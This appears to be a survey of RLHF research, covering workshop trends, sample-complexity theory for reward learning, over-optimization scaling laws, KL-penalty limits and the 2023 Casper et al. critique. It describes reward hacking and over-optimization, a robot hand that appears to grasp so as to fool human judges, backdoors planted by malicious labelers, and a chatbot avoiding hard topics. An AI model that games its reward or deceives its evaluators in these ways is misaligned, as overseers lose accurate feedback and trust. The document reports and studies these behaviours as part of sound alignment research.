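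All nine organizers of the second *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* were at universities, four at the University of Washington and one each at Sungkyunkwan University, Seoul National University, Pennsylvania State University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Minnesota. One of the four speakers was from Microsoft Research Asia, and Google and Google DeepMind each had one panelist. Terekhov, Jain and colleagues had run the first workshop at NeurIPS in 2024, and four of them helped with the second.

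The topic has spread to conferences on language processing, a field that has long depended on annotators. The *Call for Papers* (2026) for an EMNLP workshop in Budapest in late October 2026 describes disagreement among labelers as often "a meaningful signal" of people's culture, language background and experience, and not just the result of mistakes. Another conference, AACL, has added a first workshop on aligning language models with values from many cultures and languages, *PlurVA-LLM* (2026).

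### From RLHF to post-training

By 2025, many organizers had stopped putting RLHF in event titles. That June, theorists met in Lyon for *Foundations of Post-training* (2025), a workshop at COLT, the main conference on learning theory. ICLR (2025) accepted a workshop on scaling post-training for its 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. The organizers wrote that post-training was no longer "a final adaptation step" and used a fast-growing share of the computing power behind leading models. They added that academics were only beginning to develop methods that scale. Reward modeling was one of their listed topics.

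Teaching also came to treat RLHF as one part of a larger subject. In 2023, Lambert and Ustalov taught a tutorial devoted to RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a short course by Tong Zhang, a professor at the University of Illinois, covers it in the second of three lectures, after a general account of post-training and before reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

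The organizers also changed. This table counts them by employer for the meetings where every organizer's affiliation is public.

| Meeting | Universities and public institutes | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2023, RLHF tutorial | 0 | 2 |
| ICML 2023, preference-based learning | 1 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2023, tutorial on preferences | 1 | 1 |
| ICML 2024, models of human feedback | 6 | 1 |
| COLT 2025, foundations of post-training | 4 | 2 |
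| ICLR 2026, scaling post-training | 4 | 4 (one also at a university) |
| CHI 2026, human–AI interaction | 7 | 4 |
| ICML 2026, pluralistic alignment | 9 | 0 |

Company employees filled seven of the nine places in 2023, although several of them worked on bandits and ranking, which are long-established academic subjects. From 2024, university researchers were the majority at most of the meetings about people and their values. Companies kept a larger share at meetings about large-scale training because they have the computers it requires. Eight meetings are a small sample, and they are weak evidence of who wrote the papers.

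No workshop on ICML's 2026 list has RLHF or human feedback in its title, and the workshop on models of human feedback didn't return. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that they received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44, though they thought about 70 would have made great workshops. They sometimes passed over a returning group to give a new one a chance, and they turned down most of the 60 or more proposals with "agentic AI" in the title. A missing workshop might have been rejected for any of these reasons, or its organizers might not have applied, so the 2026 programs don't show that RLHF went out of fashion.

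The tutorials are also weak evidence that RLHF has become an academic subject. Vernade and White (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials* that they chose seven from 52 submissions and invited three more. None of the ten titles mentions RLHF, though post-training was one of six topics they had suggested to applicants.

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop submissions for December. Again, no title mentions RLHF or human feedback, and three mention post-training. In a notice from ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, the organizers of one of these three workshops describe current practice as "largely heuristic".

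A count of RLHF papers per year would be better evidence than workshop titles, but nobody appears to have published a reproducible one. Counts of AI safety papers cover a much wider area. A search for "RLHF" would miss most work from before 2021, including Christiano and colleagues' paper, and pick up many papers that mention the method only in passing. Counting DPO, AI-labeled preferences or RLVR as RLHF would change the total a great deal, and Kaufmann and colleagues' conditions would exclude all three from the core of the field. A reproducible count would need published search terms and a published rule for borderline cases. It would also need to report RLHF papers as a share of all papers, as well as a total, because the conferences have grown so quickly.

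## What theorists proved about learned rewards

OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, and nobody knew whether 10,000 would have been enough. Statisticians and bandit theorists had long studied sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) applied tools from both fields to InstructGPT's training method in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

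The three Berkeley researchers mostly treated RLHF as a contextual bandit problem in which the reward is an answer's true score. The learner has no access to that score, only to previously collected comparisons between answers.

### Estimating scores from comparisons

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true score is

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\star \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and the answer, and $\theta^\star$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights. For a language model, $\phi$ would usually be what the network computes just before its last layer. Labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The learner uses the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the observed choices most probable. InstructGPT's reward model minimizes the same loss.

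With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out a small correction term, the estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the Bradley–Terry curve can have over the allowed range of scores. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that errors count only in the directions that the comparisons tested. If every comparison sets a short answer against a long one and the answers are otherwise alike, the bound limits the error in the weight on length and puts no limit on the error in the weight on accuracy.

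That causes trouble once a policy starts looking for the highest score. Suppose labelers have compared answer A with answer B 1,000 times and preferred A 700 times. They have compared answer C with B only twice and preferred C both times. Set B's score at 0. The loss for A is lowest at $\log(700/300)$, or 0.85, which matches a 70% win rate. For C the loss is $-2\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted chance that C beats B. Raising C's score always raises $P$ and lowers the loss, so maximum likelihood pushes C's score toward infinity, and a policy trained to maximize the score always writes C. (Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, so in their version C would get a very high score instead of an infinite one.)

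Two wins are weak evidence that an answer is better than B, because an answer that beats B only 40% of the time will still win twice in a row with probability $0.4^2$, or 0.16. Searching for a high score makes this worse because the search covers many answers. If ten such answers are each compared with B twice, the chance that at least one wins both times is $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or about 83%.

A pessimistic estimate scores each answer at the bottom of its plausible range. One way is to find the lowest true win rate that would produce a record this good at least 5% of the time. For C, that is the $p$ for which $p^2 = 0.05$, about 22%, which gives a score of −1.24. For A it is about 67.5%, a score of 0.73, so the pessimistic policy writes A. It would switch to C if C had eight wins and no losses, because C's lower bound would then be $0.05^{1/8}$, about 69%, which is above A's.

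Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to all the weights at once. They collect every $\theta$ that lies within the error bound of the estimate, and choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. Its shortfall against the best possible policy is at most

$$C\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

where $\Lambda$ is small if the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the best policy would write. They don't have to cover every possible answer. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

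They also built a problem that maximum likelihood doesn't solve, however much data it has. Four answers have true scores of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. One comparison is between the second and third answers, and all the rest are between the first two. The second answer has a 27% chance of beating the third. If it does, maximum likelihood ranks the first two answers above the others, which costs the policy at least a full point, and more comparisons between the first two can't correct the mistake. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons showed the same difference between the two methods. The pessimistic method can also find the fourth answer, which no labeler saw, because its features are the difference between those of the first two.

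Zhu and colleagues say that their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for InstructGPT's KL penalty, since the penalty also keeps the policy near familiar answers. The two methods match only partially, because the penalty depends on how often the starting model writes an answer, while pessimism depends on how often labelers have judged answers like it. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reward model gives C a score of 4. The best-policy formula from the derivation of DPO then gives C a probability of 99.8%. With the pessimistic scores, it gives A 80%, B 19%, and C less than 2%.

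If the starting model wrote C only once in 10,000 answers, however, the KL penalty alone would hold C to about 8%. The penalty is therefore a reasonable substitute for pessimism when the compared answers came from the starting model, because answers that model rarely writes also have few comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues also analyze OpenAI's practice of splitting each ranking into pairs. They use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a labeler picks a favorite by the Bradley–Terry rule extended to several options, then picks a favorite from the rest, and so on. If answers A, B and C score 1, 0 and 0, the chance of the ranking A, B, C is $\frac{e}{e+2} \times \frac{1}{2}$, or 0.288. Treating the three pairs as separate comparisons gives $0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.5$, or 0.267, because it ignores that the pairs come from one ranking.

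By this analysis, OpenAI's shortcut and the exact likelihood both reach the right weights with enough data, but the shortcut needs more labeled data in the long run. In simulations, the exact likelihood's advantage was larger with nine answers per ranking than with four.

### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

Anyone who knows the rewards can work out the comparisons, but the reverse isn't true, so learning from comparisons ought to be harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that the extra difficulty is small or nil for a wide range of preference models. The three Princeton researchers didn't design a new learning algorithm for their main result. They took any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards, and put an interface between it and the labelers. The interface works as follows:

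1. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the labelers' choices so far, and one fixed reference output.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new output, the interface checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how far that output lies above or below the reference.
3. If they agree, it returns that number without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, labelers compare the output with the reference many times. The interface converts the win rate into a score difference (70% becomes 0.85) and drops the reward functions that no longer fit.

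The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with as many trials as it would have needed with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most of the order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. In this formula, $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities, and $g(\epsilon)$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate while still coming within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. The bound doesn't depend on the number of trials, so a long training run doesn't need more labelers than a short one. It also favors asking questions during training over InstructGPT's order of work. Without a good dataset to begin with, Wang and colleagues note, learning the whole reward function first means exploring the environment, which is at least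 as hard as the reinforcement learning itself.

Wang and colleagues' result requires that the curve be known in advance and that its slope stay above zero. They prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify from any number of comparisons. For example, labelers who never made a mistake would reveal the order of three answers but not the distances between them. You couldn't tell whether a policy that always gives the middle answer is better than one that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the distances matter for every prompt, because the objective trades score against drift. RLHF therefore relies on labelers being inconsistent in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes.

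The number of comparisons needed also depends on the slope. For the Bradley–Terry curve, the slope is $P(1-P)$, the quantity that the Stanford textbook uses to choose comparisons. The smallest slope is 0.197 if scores can differ by at most 1, and 0.0066 if they can differ by up to 5. Since the bound divides by the square of the smallest slope, the wider range multiplies the number of comparisons by about 870. The bound by Zhu and colleagues has the same weakness. Both bounds describe the worst case, and a real project would probably need far fewer comparisons.

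If labelers rank $K$ outputs at a time, the number of queries can fall by a factor of up to $K$. Wang and colleagues doubt their own result here because it assumes that a labeler who sees several copies of the same two outputs would judge each pair independently, which people don't do.

Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that don't come from any score. Experiments since the 1960s have found people whose preferences run in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no single answer is best, but a policy that picks each with probability one third wins half its comparisons against any of them. Such a policy is called a von Neumann winner, and one always exists. To find it, Wang and colleagues let two copies of the learner compete, each earning a reward when labelers prefer its output.

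### Learning from a fixed file of comparisons

University groups that download a public dataset can't ask its labelers anything more. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this situation, which theorists call offline learning. Their method keeps all the reward functions that explain the recorded choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they don't require the reward to be linear, so neural networks qualify. With $N$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy falls short of any target policy by at most

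$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every problem, $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of reward functions, and $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the choice curve. The important term is $C_r$, which measures how poorly the data cover the target policy. If it is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing. With one choice of settings, the method also has a weaker guarantee that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that generated one side of the comparisons.

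Coverage is harder to get when labelers judge whole outputs. If the target policy makes every token at most twice as likely as the policy that produced the data, the data cover each step well. But over 100 tokens, a whole answer can be $2^{100}$ times as likely, or about $10^{30}$, so the dataset will almost certainly not contain it. Zhan and colleagues prove that in some problems, the data cover every step well and the learner still loses a fixed amount no matter how many comparisons it has. A learner that sees a reward at every step doesn't have this problem. They believe this is the first proven gap between offline learning from comparisons and offline learning from per-step rewards.

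This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, because their learner can try new outputs and ask for feedback on them, which a learner with a fixed dataset can't do. The theory therefore supports the practical finding that methods using newly generated answers tend to outperform DPO trained on stored ones.

By early 2024, there were enough theoretical papers for *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) to sort them into online and offline strands. Most of these papers analyze algorithms that estimate the value of each action, whereas *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization* analyzes policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. Pace and Schölkopf (2024) combined the two strands in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm has a fixed dataset of past behavior but can also request preferences about outputs that it simulates with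 a learned model of the environment. It is pessimistic about anything the dataset covers badly, but optimistic when choosing queries, so it requests preferences about outputs that might be the best. Its guarantee still depends on how well the dataset covers the best policy. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes theoretical understanding of the offline problem as still relatively limited, and names ensuring sufficient caution as a main difficulty.

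### Conditions that language models don't meet

The table lists the main conditions behind the three 2023 results and how they compare with practice.

| Condition | Required by | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score is linear in fixed features | Zhu and colleagues | Training the reward model changes the features as well as the weights |
| The true reward is among the candidates | All three | Nobody can check this for a neural network, and it fails if preferences run in a circle |
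| The curve from score differences to choices is known | All three | Labs assume the Bradley–Terry curve |
| The data cover the target policy | Zhu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues | Measuring coverage exactly requires the true reward |
| The learner finds the exact best policy for its estimates | Zhu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues | PPO improves a policy gradually and may stop well short |
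| Labelers judge the same pair repeatedly and independently | Wang and colleagues | InstructGPT mostly used one labeler per comparison |

The first condition matters most for anyone who wants to calculate a number from the bound by Zhu and colleagues. Their version for nonlinear rewards contains an error term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Zhan and colleagues avoid that difficulty, but their planning step is computationally hard in general, so they suggest an approximation that turns the set of plausible rewards into an extra penalty.

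A lab can't use any of the three bounds to work out how many comparisons to buy. The advice about coverage applies more widely, since the example with A, B and C doesn't depend on linear features or exact optimization. A reward model that shares parameters across answers will rarely give C an enormous score from only two comparisons, but it can still overrate kinds of answers that labelers seldom saw.

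### How over-optimization grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI had measured this problem in practice in October 2022, before the theorems and ChatGPT, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments to draw a precise curve was too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices on 100,000 pairs, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimized policies against a small model and checked how the gold model scored the results.

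The small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R = s\,(a - b \log s), \qquad s = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the policy and its starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $s = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the score returns to its starting value at $s = e^{a/b}$. The second point is always at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the first. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 20, and all the gains are gone at 148.

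For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of $n$ answers, the curve was $R = s(a - bs)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it held for values up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

Bigger reward models and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a new size. They found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons.

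Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty casts doubt on its value as protection. Runs with different penalties reached the same gold score at the same divergence. The penalty raised only the small model's score for a given divergence, and it made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would. They therefore set it to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

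This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that labelers disliked InstructGPT models trained without a penalty, because a run of fixed length goes further past the peak without one. But it means somebody has to know where the peak is, and the learned score doesn't show it.

One limit of this setup is that the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so its choices lacked the noise that Wang and colleagues need to recover the sizes of rewards. Gao and colleagues corrected the scale afterward, using graded preferences from the gold model. Another network of the same family can also probably imitate a gold model more easily than it could imitate a group of people.

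Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned score equals the true score plus such noise, and both the true score and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An answer with a learned score of 4 then has an expected true score of 2, and one with a learned score of 8 has an expected true score of 4. The expected true score rises only half as fast as the learned score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors must have a different distribution or something other than noise must be involved.

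### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can keep a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The paper models the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. The answer depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Incomes and earthquake sizes are often described as heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution has light tails.

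If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance that the reward's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. The starting model then writes an answer with an error above a million once in a trillion tries. A new policy that writes such answers once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence is only about 0.00015, so at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 the penalty is 0.000003 points. Users would see no improvement, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 would be the same as before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017 points.

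If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without bound. All of these conditions are doubtful for language models. A model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so neither reward nor error can be strictly unbounded, and Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as heavy-tailed if it behaves like one over the range it covers. They also say that independence seems to fail in practice. For instance, a reward model that favors long answers makes errors that depend on the answer.

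To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, where the evidence was ambiguous. They also used a search method developed for jailbreaks to look for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that output the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model.

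The total reward had light tails in these two models, which suggests but doesn't prove that the error did too. The dangerous policies therefore probably weren't available. Two models are a small sample, though, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors. Even where the dangerous policies exist, training might not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

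Some theorists worry about the common practice of adjusting $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence at a target. Under a fixed KL limit with heavy-tailed reward errors, a policy that already has a large reward gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by writing better answers, and it may even sacrifice quality to do so. Limiting the range of the reward prevents this failure and is easy to do.

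For assumption 3, this means the KL penalty can't be the whole explanation for RLHF's success, as Kwa and colleagues also conclude. The KL penalty works when the reward model's errors are mild in the region where the penalty keeps the policy, and whether they are mild depends on the reward model and its data.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines a good proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like typical human drivers, but a policy optimized for average speed did worse on the true objective than the human drivers. The correlation held only on the states and actions that the base policy visited,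 which is another form of the coverage problem.

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that this can be ineffective and proposed instead penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each state. The difference matters for an agent that acts in the world, because one unusual action can lead to a long series of unfamiliar situations. It matters much less for a chatbot writing a single answer, because the state is the text so far and the divergences at each token already add up to the divergence for the whole answer.

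Kwa and colleagues point out that moving the KL penalty from actions to states doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails, because the weakness lies in the KL divergence itself. It grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make a rare answer ten million times as likely while barely increasing the divergence. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio, so it increases far more. For the policy in the example above, it is about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.00015.

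### Over-optimization in DPO

Rafailov, who had led the work on DPO, and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. As the models moved away from their starting point, quality rose and then fell. The team had no gold model, so they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to one from the dataset.

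The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve more strongly than they support this particular formula. Smaller models, and models held to a smaller divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but didn't stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

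The shared shape suggests that the problem comes from learning a preference from limited comparisons and then optimizing heavily for it, whether or not a separate network represents it. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but its error in AlpacaFarm was to miss a decline, which makes the decline here more convincing.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) returns to the number of comparisons. It calls the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues the closest earlier work and notes that they varied dataset size but found no explicit law for it. Most theory since 2022 has dealt with the mechanisms behind over-optimization. The 2026 paper instead tries to quantify how much over-optimization limits the performance a model can reach, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

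## The 2023 critique by 32 authors and the replies

Eight months after ChatGPT came out, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) listed 23 problems with RLHF, including over-optimization, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They reviewed more than 250 papers, many older than InstructGPT, and ran no experiments of their own. They sorted the problems by the stage of training at which they arise.

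Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, and Xander Davies of Harvard were the main writers and organizers. Of the 32 authors, eight were at MIT, four each at Berkeley and Cambridge, three each at Harvard and ETH Zurich, and seven at seven other universities. Of the other three, one was at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, one was at EffiSciences, a French group, and one was independent. No author listed an AI company as an affiliation. Three of the five senior advisers (Anca Dragan, Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık) study robots that learn from people and had worked on preferences long before chatbots made the subject popular.

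Krasheninnikov, one of the Cambridge authors, gave the working title as "RLHF is Not All You Need" in a talk abstract, *Reinforcement learning from human feedback and AI safety*. The finished paper uses the phrase as the heading of a part on other safety methods. Casper and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2023. ICLR's 2025 program lists it as a poster, with the abstract unchanged from the preprint of nearly two years earlier.

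### Twenty-three problems

Casper and colleagues use "RLHF" for methods that combine collecting feedback, training a reward model on it, and optimizing a policy against the reward model. They group the problems under these three headings and add a fourth for problems from training the reward model and the policy together. They also label every problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental if only a different method could.

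| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | An example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | 6 | 4 | A malicious labeler prefers harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears, which plants a backdoor |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Many reward models fit the same comparisons, and training may find a bad one |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | A chatbot learns to steer people away from difficult topics, where it would score badly |
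| Reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | Answers that the reward model underrates disappear from the data, so labelers can't correct the error |

Of the 23 problems, fifteen concern the feedback or the reward model, including eight of the ten fundamental ones, so a better optimizer than PPO would not solve most of the 23.

Part of the trouble with feedback is how researchers describe it. The usual description is

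$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ writes an example $x_i$. A person $\mathcal{H}$, who has a fixed reward function, responds with $y_i$, which depends on the example and on some random noise $\epsilon_i$. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues propose a replacement:

$$x_i \sim s(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{H}^{s}_j, c^{s}_i), \qquad y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\, \mathcal{H}^{f}_j,\, c^{f}_i\big)$$

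Now a person $\mathcal{H}^{s}_j$ helps produce the example, for instance by choosing what to ask the chatbot, and a person $\mathcal{H}^{f}_j$ judges it. Both come from a varied population. The terms $c^{s}_i$ and $c^{f}_i$ represent the circumstances in which each person acts, and $v$ represents what the judge sees, which may be only part of what happened. The noise term is gone, so a difference between two labelers no longer counts as an error by default. Casper and colleagues use this formulation to describe what current methods leave out, and they don't turn it into a training procedure.

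The heading on joint training covers a dilemma about when to collect comparisons. If a company collects them all first, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, the policy will drift toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If labelers keep judging the latest policy's answers instead, errors can reinforce themselves. For example, if the reward model slightly underrates blunt answers, the policy writes fewer of them, labelers see fewer of them, and eventually the score for bluntness rests on almost no recent evidence. Collecting new comparisons very often also wastes information from the old ones. Casper and colleagues suggest monitoring the KL divergence, or training several reward models and tracking how much they disagree.

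### Two tractable problems and two fundamental ones

One tractable problem is that labelers can't always see what matters. Casper and colleagues cite a project that trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging flat pictures of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it was grasping. A reward model that perfectly predicted people's honest answers would still have rewarded this behavior. The remedy, which leaves RLHF itself unchanged, is to show labelers everything the policy can observe, such as a second camera view of the robot or, for a chatbot that summarizes a contract, the contract itself. But it may be hard to present so much information in a form people can follow, and a labeler with two minutes for a 40-page contract gains little from having it.

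Another tractable problem is mode collapse, in which reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that had to write cheerful text and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Less extreme cases follow from the formula for the best policy. Suppose the starting model makes the doctor in a story a woman half the time, and the reward model scores stories with a male doctor 0.1 higher. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the best policy makes a male doctor $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 148, times as likely as a female one, so more than 99% of the doctors would be men.

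Casper and colleagues point out that less variety is sometimes good. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, it is better for it to always answer "probably" than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. For cases like the doctors, Casper and colleagues would use forms of reinforcement learning that aim for a chosen mix of outputs instead of the highest score. People would still supply the feedback, and a reward model would still learn from it.

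A fundamental problem is that rich feedback costs more to collect than simple feedback such as comparisons. In the paper's example, labelers always value actions of type A at 1. They value actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook the value and count it as 0. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and a policy trained on that score picks A. But labelers value B at 4 on average, even with the cases where they overlook its value included. Comparisons recover the size of a preference only if people's inconsistency follows the Bradley–Terry curve, which it doesn't in this example.

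Numerical ratings would show the gap between 1 and 4, but rating an answer takes more thought than picking the better of two, people use scales differently, and the order in which they see the examples affects their ratings. Written comments carry even more information but are harder to turn into a reward. Casper and colleagues call the problem fundamental because richer feedback always takes more effort and budgets are limited.

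The other fundamental problem is that some tasks are too hard for people to judge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They expect this to get worse as models improve, because nobody can model the mistakes people will make about work they don't understand. They think a solution would have to stop using human feedback the way RLHF does.

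### Does the line hold?

It holds reasonably well for those four, but not for the whole list. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft and describe five of their 23 labels as marginal. Those five show that they applied two different standards. They accept that people will always make careless mistakes, yet label the problem tractable, because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce it. They say better sampling can and should reduce a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, yet label the problem fundamental, because no finite sample removes it entirely. Adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a policy fail) are tractable on their list, although they acknowledge that provable protection against realistic attacks has so far been out of reach. The same standard applied throughout would move several problems across the line. (The paper also defines "fundamental"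 with a slip. It states that RLHF "could" fully address these problems, where the argument requires "could not".)

The line between tractable and fundamental problems also depends on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues' definition requires a reward model, and they mention DPO among supervised methods that can complement or replace reinforcement learning. By this definition, a company that switched from PPO to DPO would have left RLHF and solved the fundamental problem of reward models that generalize badly. But Rafailov and colleagues later found that DPO over-optimizes too, so the problem remains without a separate reward model.

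Some of the fundamental problems aren't specific to RLHF. In the appendix that justifies each label, the entry on representing a diverse society with one reward function begins "Trivial", and Casper and colleagues add that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general, so switching methods would not remove it. The effort of giving rich feedback isn't specific to RLHF either, since demonstrations also take effort. Casper and colleagues also label it fundamental that people can't judge hard tasks, but they describe AI systems that help people judge, and they don't settle whether RLHF with such help is still RLHF.

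The labels are more useful for showing which problems need additional safeguards. For the fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend either avoiding RLHF or adding safety measures that fail in different ways, such as tests by outsiders and research into what happens inside the network. If two checks each miss 10% of a model's failures, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when both miss the same failures. Casper and colleagues warn that measures with unrelated failures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's difficulties are common to machine learning.

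### What they wanted companies to disclose

Casper and colleagues listed 11 things that companies should tell the public, or at least auditors, when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications. Five concern the people and the data:

- what data the model was pretrained on, which can reveal inherited biases
- how the company selected and trained its labelers
- how it chose the examples they judged, and how it guarded against sabotage if these came from a public product
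- what form the feedback took
- how it checked the quality of the feedback and the agreement between labelers

They ask for the reward model's loss function, its treatment of disagreement, and its test results. For the policy, they want test results that cover risky abilities such as deceiving people. The remaining three items are audit reports, a statement of expected failures, and plans for monitoring the model after release.

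Casper and colleagues anticipated the objection that such details would help others build dangerous systems. They answered that a company can usually describe its safety measures without revealing how to build the model, and that auditors can see the rest in private. They left specific policies to later work. The US Federal Trade Commission had asked OpenAI similar questions in July 2023, but Casper and colleagues note that this was a reaction to problems with ChatGPT.

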